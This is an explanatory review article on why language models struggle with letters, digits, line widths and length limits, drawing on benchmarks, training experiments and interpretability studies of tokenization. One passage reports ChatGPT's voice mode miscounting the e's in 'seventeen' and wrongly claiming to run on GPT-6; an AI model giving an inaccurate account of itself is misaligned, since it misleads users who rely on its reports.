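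The gap between 77.3% and 32.4% probably exaggerates how much better the models were at counting letters than at identifying their positions. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model can get many counts right by always answering "1", but no single answer would work as well for positions. Mistral-7B beat the ten times larger Llama-3.3-70B at counting, 71.7% to 61.9%, and its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose. A habit of answering "1" would produce this pattern, and in the balanced test by Datta and colleagues the same habit gave an accuracy of about a third.

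### Random strings and English words

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, seems to show the opposite about the number of tokens. It tested eight models with public weights and 2 to 32 billion parameters, and compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. A tokenizer has few ready-made pieces for a random string such as "xqfb", so it cuts the string more finely, which may offset the difficulty of the string being new to the model. On average, a token covered 3.2 characters of the English words and 1.9 of the random strings.

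Random strings were generally no harder than English words. Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons across models, tasks and settings and found a statistically significant difference in 25, with random strings easier in 23 of those. For example, when asked for the length of a string after seeing four solved examples, Qwen3.5-9B was right for 79% of English words and 97% of random strings. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on English words, at 76% against 64%. The random strings had the same lengths as the words, so this comparison gives some support to the idea that long tokens hide letters. Other differences between the words and the strings could also explain the results.

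Larni and colleagues also grouped the English words by number of tokens. Without reasoning tokens or solved examples, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of one-token words (43 of 44) and 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With reasoning tokens, they were correct for 100% of the one-token words and 75% of the words with six or more. Larni and colleagues take this as further evidence that tokenization causes the errors. They point to cases such as "undeclared", a ten-letter word that Gemma4-31B received as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and said had 11 letters.

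This second result is much weaker, because the groups also differ in word length. The one-token group includes "getter" and "terminal", while a word with six tokens is usually long and rare. Random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, but length could explain that too, because at the average rates above, six tokens cover about 19 letters of English and only 11 of a random string.

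The result doesn't fit the proposed explanation well either. Single-token words were the easiest, but if tokens hide their letters, these words should be the hardest for their length, since all their letters are hidden at once. They tend to be short and common, and a model may have learned their lengths.

The disagreement with CharBench is therefore smaller than it looks. Uzan and Pinter asked how often one letter occurs in words of at most ten letters. Larni and colleagues asked for the total number of letters, with no such limit on length, so longer words also had larger answers. In CharBench, too, the number of tokens mattered somewhat more when a question involved the whole word, such as counting its distinct letters, but still far less than word length. Both benchmarks are consistent with long words being hard. Separating the two effects would require comparing words of equal length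 that the tokenizer splits into different numbers of tokens.

Letting a model write reasoning tokens had uneven effects. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions. With no solved examples, its accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.5% when it used reasoning. With four examples, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 88.6% when it used reasoning, mostly because it rejected more real palindromes. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without reasoning on the easier tasks. The two modes can also differ in other ways, such as the format of the prompt, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

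Every model did very poorly on a task that gave a text of 200 to 500 words and two character positions and asked for the exact characters between them. With four examples, the best score was 6.75%, by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reached 7.4% without examples. The other models scored between 0% and 0.5%. A program can do this task with one short instruction, but a model needs the length of every token, including spaces and punctuation, and has to keep an exact running total across English texts that average 2,128 characters.

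### What causes the mistakes

Tokenization is the usual explanation for why models miscount letters. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, doubts it because "strawberry" is so common that its tokens should be familiar however the tokenizer splits it. A study by Fu and colleagues (2024), which Boman summarises, supports this doubt. It found that word and token frequency had little effect on errors, but that errors were more common with longer strings, more tokens and repeated letters.

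This is good evidence that unfamiliar tokens don't cause most errors, although "riedenheit" suggests that very rare ones can cause some. But a model can be familiar with a token without having learned its letters. Its training data can include "strawberry" in thousands of recipes, enough for it to learn a great deal about the fruit, without ever spelling the word out.

The rival explanation is that models are bad at counting, however the text is tokenized. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested this on 126 versions of language models by asking how many times "a" appears in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", where commas separate the letters so that none is hidden inside a word. Dai and Fan lengthened the sequence until the average error over 16 trials reached 5% of the length. Every model reached this limit far below the number of items its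 context window could hold. Beyond the limit, the answers jumped to round numbers, most often 500, rather than drifting gradually away from the correct count.

Dai and Fan saw part of the cause in Gemma 3 27B, which made its first mistake at 27 items. Up to about that point, a simple linear measure of the model's internal activity rose in step with the count, but then the pattern disappeared. When they replaced the activity at the repeated letters with activity from a sequence of a different length, the answer changed, so the model was using this information. Model versions that write reasoning tokens often used several times as many tokens, with little improvement or even a lower counting limit.

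Weak counting can explain failures on long inputs, such as finding characters by position in a text of two thousand characters, but it is a poor explanation for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model that can count 26 separate a's should have no trouble counting three r's if it can see the individual letters. It also has to pick out the r's from the other letters, but that seems a small addition.

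For short words, then, the main difficulty is probably the extra step that tokenization creates, getting from the token to its letters and using them in the answer. Longer words and repeated letters give this step more chances to go wrong, so the findings about length and repetition don't rule out tokenization as a cause of errors. The weak effect of token count in CharBench doesn't rule it out either. Splitting a word of a given length into more tokens makes the tokens shorter, which could make their letters easier to recover, but it also gives the model more pieces to combine.

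Boman proposes experiments to test the explanations. One would give a model the same word as different sequences of valid tokens, for example "strawberry" as one token and as ten single letters, and compare the answers. Another would insert a correct spelling before the model answers, and then a spelling with an error, to see whether the model's letter count changes to match. Even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that tokenization was the only cause, because changing the input affects every later step.

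### Letter counting in late 2026

By the end of 2025 the leading models could answer the original strawberry question, but they may have memorized that particular answer. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes examples from November 2025 in which small variations of the question still caused errors in ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Adding an extra r to "strawberry" and a confusing remark in brackets was enough to mislead Gemini. These failures were selected from a few attempts, so they show that the weakness still existed but not how common it was.

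The newest models do far better on tasks of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, without code or other tools, on tasks that most people find easy. One group of tasks includes reversing and editing strings, along with sorting, simple arithmetic and following rules about format. Each task came in four similar versions, and the score is the estimated chance that a model gets all four right four times in a row. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on this group, Gemini 4 Carbon 97.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 83.3%.

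The tasks test more than letter counting, but at least one earlier model had failed each of them, so they should be harder than an ordinary question about a word. Given time to reason, the best models now seem to count the letters of ordinary words almost without error.

Much of this depends on reasoning. With less of it, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the same tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A model that writes out a word letter by letter turns the hidden letters into separate tokens that it can then count. The smaller and faster models are also much less reliable, and GPT-6 Luna scored only 30.0% even at its highest setting. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 wrong answers in which a model had slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest, fastest models. In 42 of the 132, the model had worked out the correct result and then written a different one.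 (People slip too. Three of the four who had to list the capital letters in one sentence left out or added a letter.)

The old mistakes persist in products that run a fast model or leave little time for reasoning, and many people use AI through such products. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that the AI summaries in Google's search results still found p's in "Google". In September, Landymore (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that ChatGPT's voice mode had told a user that "seventeen" has three e's. It spelled the word correctly, with four e's, but still gave the count as three. The voice mode said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here.

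## Tasks and instructions that turn on letters, digits and layout

Many ordinary requests depend on single characters, as does the less practical task of counting the r's in "strawberry". An office worker may want a model to hide part of a card number, line up the columns of a table or write exactly 100 words. The worker will judge the result by its characters and words, while the model receives and produces tokens. In nearly all such tasks the input determines the right answer, so the feature that decides success is present in the input, but only implicitly.

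A model can fail in several ways. It can misread the instruction and hide the last four digits instead of all the others. It can understand the instruction but misread the text and hide the wrong digits. It can also write something that breaks the instruction and be unable to check it. The user sees a wrong answer each time, but a clearer instruction helps only in the first case.

### Masking a phone number

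Suppose a user asks a model to replace all but the last four digits of the phone number 40516598483 with X's. The right answer is XXXXXXX8483. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, and any leftover digits form a shorter last token. The phone number therefore becomes four tokens (405, 165, 984 and 83), and the boundary between hidden and visible digits falls inside the third.

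| Token | Digits to hide | Digits to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 405 | 405 | |
| 165 | 165 | |
| 984 | 9 | 84 |
| 83 | | 83 |

To find the boundary, the model needs the length of each token. The lengths add up to 11, so it has to hide seven digits. The tokens 405 and 165 contain the first six, and the seventh is the first digit of 984. The model also has to know that this digit is a 9, which the token's ID doesn't show.

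Writing the answer is also difficult. The same tokenizer would normally split 8483 into 848 and 3, and neither token occurs in the input, so the model can't simply copy them. To produce 848, it has to join the last two digits of 984 to the first digit of 83.

If each digit had its own token, the boundary before the last four digits couldn't fall inside a token, but the model would still have to count back from the end to find it.

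*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of practical character-level tasks, includes a harder masking task with three rules in one prompt. Phone numbers keep their first three and last four digits, card numbers their first six and last four, and 18-digit identity numbers their first six and last two. In one published answer, GPT-4 masked the phone number and the card number correctly but none of the five identity numbers. It left the last four digits visible in four of them and the last five in the other.

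Hou and colleagues attribute this error to tokenization. But the first six and last four digits are what a card number should keep, so GPT-4 may have applied the card-number rule to most of the identity numbers. If so, it misinterpreted the instruction, and finer tokens might not have helped.

### Digit groups and arithmetic

Grouping digits also affects arithmetic, because addition has to line up digits with the same place value. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 123456 into 123 and 456. The token 123 then stands for 1.23 million in the first number and 123 thousand in the second. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups from the right instead, splitting 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, so that each token has a fixed place value.

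Bie and colleagues asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, up to 100 digits each, and to write just the answer. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes, did better on long numbers when the length was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left at the end. Most of its errors came from adding the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, made this mistake, the shift was most often three places. For Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which use one token per digit, it was typically one place.

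The size of the misalignment thus matches the size of the tokens, which is good evidence that tokenization shapes these errors. Smaller tokens don't necessarily prevent them, since the models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign numbers more often overall. On short sums, how numbers are split into tokens hardly matters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, which uses multi-digit tokens, got every simple addition right, and that Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, got 98.5% right.

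Tokens also determine how much a model must work out at each step of writing. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated this effect from the effect on reading. They trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers and varied independently how the models received the numbers and how they wrote the sum. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, whether they received digits or whole numbers. Models that had to write the sum as a single token learned less reliably.

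Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the output drives the difference and that the form of the input hardly matters. Their best-trained models support the claim about output but not the one about input. Among those models that wrote the sum as one token, accuracy was 98.9% with separate digits as input and 85.3% with whole numbers. Input and output both seem to matter, as they do in the phone number example, where a model that has identified every digit still has to produce 848 in one step.

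### Ten practical tasks

Hou and colleagues presented SubTokenTest, a benchmark of ten tasks, at the language technology conference ACL in July 2026. They tested nine models on 1,700 items. Besides masking, the tasks include decoding Morse code, restoring words spelled with lookalike characters, finding objects on a game map drawn with characters, and deciding whether a Gomoku board contains five stones in a row. Hou and colleagues kept the logic simple so that errors would mostly come from mishandling characters.

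In one task, the model reads a typing log and has to work out the final text. For example, if ← stands for the backspace key, "houswr←←e" gives "house". The table shows the share of correct answers on this and five other measures. Of the four models, only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 write reasoning tokens before they answer.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a word as a series of keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
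| Work out the text from a typing log | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Mask all sensitive numbers in a text | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
| Answer questions about a Sokoban map | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Judge a Gomoku board (diagonal lines) | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Align a table | 41% | 23.9% | 21% | 36% |

The typing log gives the clearest contrast between R1 and V3. DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, and they share a tokenizer, so they received essentially the same input. Missing information therefore can't explain V3's score of zero. Difficulty reading the letters may not fully explain it either, because the model also has to track what each backspace deletes, which is hard to do in an answer of a few tokens.

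The low scores for tables are harder to interpret. Tokenization may contribute, because a model has to work out how many spaces each cell needs to align a column, and tokenizers often merge several spaces into one token. But the measure counts a table as aligned only if its format matches the reference exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model also scored 57.1%, well above GPT-5, even though it filled in only about a fifth of the cells correctly, so the scores are weak evidence of how well either model aligns tables.

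SubTokenTest also doesn't present the same item in different tokens, so it can't show how many errors tokenization causes. Hou and colleagues did use linear probes on one weak model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which got none of the typing logs right. After the first two or three layers, the probes could partly recover how often each letter occurred in a string, with the best results on normal words and special symbols and the worst on random letters. The typing logs also require the order of the letters, which even perfect letter counts wouldn't give, so the model may have had only part of the information it needed.

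In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on ten other tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. People averaged 89.24%, and OpenAI's o3, the best of more than 20 models, averaged 65.60%. The gap varied widely between tasks. o3 scored 96.37% at counting how often a word or character occurs in a text, above the human average of 89.06%. But it scored only 26.95%, compared with 95.61% for people, on a task that includes recognizing characters drawn as a 16-by-16 grid of zeros and ones.

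A person looking at the grid sees the rows stacked on top of each other and recognizes the shape at a glance, but a language model receives the rows as a single sequence and has to recover the shape by combining positions across every row to work out which marks lie above which. The models tested in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had already come close to solving several of the SubTokenTest tasks.

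### The cost of spelling things out

DeepSeek-R1 succeeds on these tasks largely by writing the characters of each token separately in its reasoning, which takes many tokens. On the keystroke tasks, R1 produced 2,102 tokens on average, compared with 21 for V3 and 1,011 for GPT-5.

The number of tokens a model needs depends on how much material it has to work through. Hou and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini at its high and low reasoning settings. On diagonal lines in Gomoku, the lower setting cut average output from 15,259 tokens to 2,310, and accuracy fell from 97% to 42%. On the keystroke tasks, it cut output by two thirds, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. On masking, the model used a quarter of the tokens and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%. A Gomoku board has 225 squares, while a word or phone number has about a dozen characters, which a model can spell out in few tokens.

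Writing more doesn't help a model that makes mistakes in the spelling itself. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs averaged 2,311 tokens on the keystroke tasks, even more than R1, but got none of the typing logs right.

Hou and colleagues also found that too much reasoning can make a model's answers worse. They had a 7-billion-parameter model of the same kind convert biological sequences of 20 units, and forced it to reason for a fixed number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384. If it began to stop early, they inserted the word "Wait", and if it ran over, they cut it off. Its answers improved at first, levelled off between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and then got clearly worse.

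This can happen because a model may misread the material each time it goes back to it. In one of the failures, the model had already worked out the correct answer, but then listed the original sequence again as a check and copied it wrongly. Its final answer had 24 letters instead of 20.

The curve comes from one small model on one type of task, and the model didn't choose when to stop, so the curve is poor evidence about larger models that decide how long to reason. On every task in the comparison, o4-mini did better at the high setting than at the low one.

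Still, a large model can get stuck while checking. In one Gomoku game, DeepSeek-R1 kept counting 16 characters in a row of 15 because it repeatedly wrote out a run of three W's as four. It noticed that its count conflicted with the instructions, but it couldn't find the mistake and had no independent way to correct it. It dropped the last character, carried on, and reported that nobody had won, when in fact black had.

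### Keeping to a length

A model given a length limit must also check the length of the text it writes. In TASE, Zhao and colleagues asked models to count the words in a given English text, or the characters in a Chinese or Korean one, and to write a text of an exact length, from 5 to 254 units. People scored 98.17% on the two tasks together, and o3 scored 93.67%. Most other models scored far lower, including DeepSeek-R1 at 52.17% and Claude Opus 4 at 28.65%.

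Averaged over all the models, accuracy in writing to an exact length was above 60% for texts of fewer than ten words and below 10% for texts of more than 75. Accuracy in counting the words in a finished text also fell, from above 60% to below 20%. Only o3 stayed between 80% and 100% across the range. A model that can't count the words in a finished text can't check the length of its own writing, so these results suggest that poor counting is one reason models miss the target length.

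Difficulty counting words does not seem to be the only reason models miss length targets. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters only to count the words in texts. This had almost no effect on how well the models kept to a length. On a benchmark scored out of 100, Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7.

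What did help was a reward for hitting the target. If the user asks for c words and the model writes L, the reward is

max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

so 90 words instead of 100 earn 0.9. This reward alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 53.84 to 70.94. Combining it with practice in counting the model's own answers raised the score to 80.57. Counting was useful, then, but only once training also gave the model a reason to act on it.

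Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and its retrained versions. The probes could estimate an answer's length from the activity at its last token, as early as the second layer. This may be an unused feature, although probes alone can't confirm that. A good estimate can also fall short of an exact count, separating 100 words from 200 but not 100 from 101.

Timing probably adds to the problem. A model that answers directly can't take back words it has already written, so counting them at the end is too late. With reasoning tokens, it can draft the text, number the words and revise before answering, which may be how o3 did so well. A character limit, such as 200 for a short notice, is harder still because the model has to add up the lengths of its tokens.

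### Edits that change only the tokens

Tokenization makes it hard for a model to recover characters, and it can also hide differences between token sequences from the reader. A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but many token sequences decode to the same text. For example, a reader can't tell whether a model wrote "unbelievable" as one token or as "un", "bel" and "ievable".

*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) argues that models are misled when they edit because the same word can be written in different tokens. The researchers put square brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, not counting very common ones, and told open-weight models to replace only the bracketed words. Across more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the same word again in different tokens. The paper calls these "phantom edits" and says that the model "believes"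 it has replaced the word because the tokens have changed.

The brackets may offer a simpler explanation. A word right after an opening bracket has no space before it, so it usually gets a different token than it would in running text. A model that copies the word but drops the bracket will therefore usually change the token without trying to edit the word.

The breakdown for one model, Gemma3-4B, fits this explanation. In 72.2% of its phantom edits, one token replaced one other token, a pattern that Ayoobi and colleagues link to pairs that differ only in a leading space. Copying could also explain some of the edits that changed the number of tokens, since many words are a single token only with a leading space or only without one.

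Ayoobi and colleagues then blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits. The share of such edits fell to about 5% or less, and the models made more real replacements. They conclude that the models could already do the task and that the alternative tokens had interfered. But blocking the tokens that spell the old word makes a model likely to write a new one, whatever its reason for repeating the old one. A better test would be to mark the words without changing the spacing, for instance by listing them in the instruction, and see whether the phantom edits remain.

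The experiment shows that comparing tokens is a bad way to check an edit, because the tokens can change while the wording stays the same. The check has to use the decoded text, as Zhang and colleagues did when they turned each answer back into text before counting its words for the reward. The experiment doesn't show that models mistake a change of tokens for a change of wording.

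## Which distinctions training teaches a model to make

Two models can receive the same tokens and still differ in which distinctions they make. The tokenizer determines which differences in a text reach the network, but the network learns to use them by predicting the next token. If a difference rarely changes the next token, training does little to make the network track it. The letters inside a token are one example, because people seldom write about how words are spelled. The number of characters in a line is also not visible in the tokens, but models learn to count it because it determines where each line ends in some documents.

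### The cost of merging two situations

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. The setup has a finite set of world states, or ways things might be, each with a probability. For every state w and context c (the text so far), P_w(· | c) gives the probability of each possible next token. An encoding assigns a code to each state. If two states get the same code, the model has merged them and must make the same prediction for both in any given context.

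The best prediction for a group of merged states is the average of their separate predictions, weighted by how likely each state is. If the states call for different predictions, the average suits each of them less well than its own prediction would. The extra prediction loss is

excess loss = average over training contexts c of Σ_x π_x · JS_x(c)

where π_x is the total probability of group x. JS_x(c), the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average number of bits lost in context c by using the group's shared prediction instead of each state's own. None of these terms can be negative, so they can't cancel out. The excess loss is therefore zero only if merged states give the same next-token probabilities in every context that training contains.

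Suppose a collection of texts describes two towns equally often, and the towns differ only in their Sunday opening hours. After "On Sundays the shops are", the next token is always "open" for one town and "closed" for the other. A model that distinguishes the towns can predict this token with certainty, so its loss there is zero. If a model treats the towns as the same, the best it can do is give each word a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 1 bit. If only one token in 1,000 depends on the opening hours, merging the towns increases the average loss by 0.001 bit per token.

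The increase in loss is even smaller if the states only shift the odds of the next word. If the next word were "open" 60% of the time for one town and 40% for the other, merging them would increase the loss by about 0.03 bits in those contexts, or 0.00003 bits per token overall.

Such a small gain may not justify keeping the towns separate. Dalla Riva models a pressure towards simplicity by adding a second penalty, β times the complexity of the encoding, where complexity is the average number of bits needed to specify a state's code. Telling two equally likely towns apart takes 1 bit, so the distinction lowers the total penalty only if β is below 0.001. A distinction that determined one token in ten would be worth keeping until β reached 0.1.

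Dalla Riva assumes this penalty and doesn't claim that it is what real training minimises. The theorem describes the best possible predictor for a given encoding, not how training proceeds. A real network may also store a weak distinction faintly, making it unreliable instead of removing it. But the result does explain why a larger network isn't enough by itself. It has room for more distinctions, but the training text determines which of them improve prediction.

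### Differences that no text reveals

Some differences between world states never affect text. Dalla Riva calls two states linguistically equivalent if P_w₁(· | c) = P_w₂(· | c) for every possible context c, including contexts nobody has written. No training text can reward a model for telling such states apart. If two states aren't equivalent, some collection of text could teach the difference, but a particular collection does so only if it includes contexts where the two distributions differ.

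Linguistic equivalence requires much more than a feature being absent from one input. An upset caller and a calm one may both appear in a transcript as "Fine", but they aren't linguistically equivalent if upset callers are more likely to write a complaint the next day. An agent with other senses may still distinguish linguistically equivalent states. How much text reveals about sensations is a separate question.

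### Prompts, new tasks and further training

A user can change a trained model's prompt but not its weights, the numbers set by training. Dalla Riva considers all the pairs of states for which at least one prompt would make the model respond differently to the two states. This set already accounts for every possible prompt, so no wording or list of examples can enlarge it. In-context learning, which means learning from examples in the prompt, can therefore only select among distinctions the model can already make.

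This result is weaker than it may sound. The right prompt can still bring out a distinction that the model makes only in certain contexts, and reasoning tokens can make an available distinction easier to use. The result also assumes that what the model receives about each state stays fixed, so it doesn't apply if the user adds new evidence, such as a note about the caller's tone. And in a real network, two different texts nearly always lead to at least slightly different probabilities, so the result, taken strictly, rules out little except telling identical texts apart. In practice, the problem is usually that the outputs differ too little to be useful.

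New tasks can depend on distinctions that training never required. Suppose the texts about the two towns never mentioned Sundays. The simplest encoding with no excess loss merges the towns, so the lost distinction goes unnoticed in training. If a company then uses the model to advise shoppers, and one token in ten depends on the opening hours, merging the towns adds at least 0.1 bits of loss per token. Dalla Riva also proves that two predictors can be equally good in training and disagree in the new contexts, because the training loss doesn't determine what they do there.

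In one experiment, small models trained on English, French and German text made worse predictions on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed with each other more. This fits the theorem, but almost any account of learning would predict that a model does badly on a language it wasn't trained on.

Further training can restore a missing distinction by changing how often it matters. If a share α of the training mix comes from new tasks, the average separation between two states is (1 − α) times the old separation plus α times the new one. For states that predict opposite tokens, the separation is the share of contexts in which they do so. Suppose the towns differ in 0.1% of the original contexts and 50% of the new ones, and a distinction has to matter in 1% of contexts for the model to keep it. The new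 tasks then need to make up (0.01 − 0.001) / (0.5 − 0.001), or about 1.8%, of the mix.

Dalla Riva concludes that post-training, the extra training that turns a general text predictor into a product, can add distinctions but can't remove those the original training required. This holds when the training mixture keeps some of the original tasks. Developers often run post-training as a separate stage, and the proof doesn't show that the older distinctions survive in that case.

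In another experiment, Dalla Riva trained small models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, without labels showing which code was balanced. The experiment varied the share of the code that kept its brackets and measured how much better the models predicted correct code than code with the brackets shuffled. With no brackets in training, the difference was −0.002, effectively zero. It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did.

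So two copies of one network, reading the same characters, differed in what they could tell apart, and a small amount of relevant text produced more than half of the full effect. But the models may not have learned to recognize balanced brackets. Shuffling also breaks local patterns, such as an opening bracket coming before a word rather than after it, and a model could detect those breaks without matching any pairs.

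These experiments all use very small models, trained on short collections such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in five languages and the *Communist Manifesto* in ten. Dalla Riva chose this small scale so that the quantities in the theorem could be calculated exactly. For large commercial models they can only be estimated roughly, and the theorem is better evidence about what training rewards than about what any particular product has learned.

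### When knowledge of letters appears

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a model learns which letters its tokens contain. The paper compares spelling to common sense, because people rarely write either down for readers who already know it.

In one study, researchers trained networks with about 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involved whole words, such as deleting "red" from a sentence or reversing the word order. The other 12 involved characters, such as deleting every r or capitalising every third letter. Each vocabulary contained all the single characters plus a set of made-up words, each stored as a single token. The words in a vocabulary were all the same length, either four, six or eight characters. Vocabulary size ranged from 256 to 32,768.

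The models had to learn the spelling of these words indirectly. If a task removes a letter from a word, the result is no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into single characters. The question then contains the word as one token, and the answer contains most of its letters as separate tokens. From many such examples, the model can learn which letters the token contains.

The models learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly, and it rose later with a larger vocabulary or longer tokens. In some settings it did not rise within the 750,000 training steps. The same was true when Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 (50,000 tokens) and Llama 2 (32,000 tokens). A version of the network that also received the characters of each token learned the tasks early at every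 vocabulary size. This suggests that the obstacle is linking tokens to their letters.

To explain the sudden rise, Cosma and colleagues use percolation theory, which studies when scattered connections join up into one large network, as when enough pores in a rock connect for water to get through. Here the points are tokens and characters, and each fact the model learns about a token's spelling adds a connection. Below a critical number of connections, the model has only isolated facts. Above it, most of the network is connected and the model can generalise. The theory predicts that the rise comes after a number of steps proportional to

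√(|V| · k)

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and k the number of characters per token. Quadrupling the vocabulary should double the wait, and going from four characters per token to eight should lengthen it by about 41%. When the researchers divided the training steps by this quantity, the rises for different vocabularies lined up.

That is good evidence for how the delay grows, at least in these small models. It is weaker evidence that a critical threshold causes the jump, because answers counted only if they were completely right, which could make gradual learning look sudden. A model that gets each of 30 characters right 90% of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about 4% of the time. At 99% per character, that rises to about 74%. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching affects the curves, but cite earlier work in which the curves for less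 strict measures bent at the same points.

The delays may also differ in commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more text, including word games and spelling lessons.

### Counting the characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have a maximum line width, so a new line starts when the next word wouldn't fit. A model that learns to predict such text has to predict the line breaks too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

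In one example, the text has a maximum width of 50 characters, which the model can infer only from the earlier lines. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called" and is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The model therefore has to count the characters in the current line, estimate the maximum width, and compare the space left with the length of a word it hasn't written yet, although its tokens don't label any of these quantities.

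The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted to every width, usually by the third line.

The model builds up its count of the characters in a line over the first two layers. Several attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The sum of their outputs is a fairly accurate count, though no single head produces one. Probes that read the count after these two layers were typically off by about five characters.

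Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either too close together to tell apart or spread over an enormous range. Giving each count its own dimension would use too much of the network's capacity. A curve through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct with less capacity.

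A curve also makes it easy to compare the current character count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One such head responds similarly with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads whose responses peak at different distances from the edge. In later layers, the space left and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates most cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

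The researchers tested whether the model uses this curve by changing it. Deleting the dimensions that carry the count made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. They also replaced the activity for 42 characters in the aluminum example with the average activity for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to shift the probability of a line break in line with the substituted count. The model therefore uses the count to predict line breaks.

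In a third test, Gurnee and colleagues made the count fail by inserting the characters @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. Records of changes to computer code use @@ as a marker, after which the length of a line may need counting from a new starting point. Some of the counting heads had learned to attend to @@ in these records, where it was a reliable cue. They also attended to it in the aluminum example, and the model stopped predicting the line break correctly. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in all. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage mostly came from code.

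Gurnee and colleagues compare the representation with place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Parts of the model's activity likewise respond to a particular range of counts, and these ranges widen as the count rises, as they do in animals' perception of number. The researchers call these parallels suggestive and imperfect.

The study and the slow learning of letters together support the idea that training text determines which hidden properties a model learns to detect. In a document with 50-character lines, each line has around 12 tokens at about four characters per token, so roughly one prediction in 12 is a line break. Very few predictions depend on how many r's a word contains. However, the two studies used very different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

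Training on fixed-width documents teaches models a character count that restarts at each new line, and doesn't reward keeping a running total for a whole answer. This may help explain why models that can wrap text still miss a 200-character limit.

### Accurate or merely useful perception

Biologists and psychologists have argued over the same question in animals. Natural selection, like training, rewards accuracy only when it improves results. In 2015, the psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues concluded that natural selection generally favours perceptions that hide the true structure of the world. They call this the interface theory of perception, by analogy with a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but don't resemble the circuits behind them.

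*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the theory with an imaginary frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too salty nor too fresh. If the frog can have only a few different perceptions of salt, it does best to perceive water as good or bad. Very fresh and very salty water then look the same to it, because both kill the eggs.

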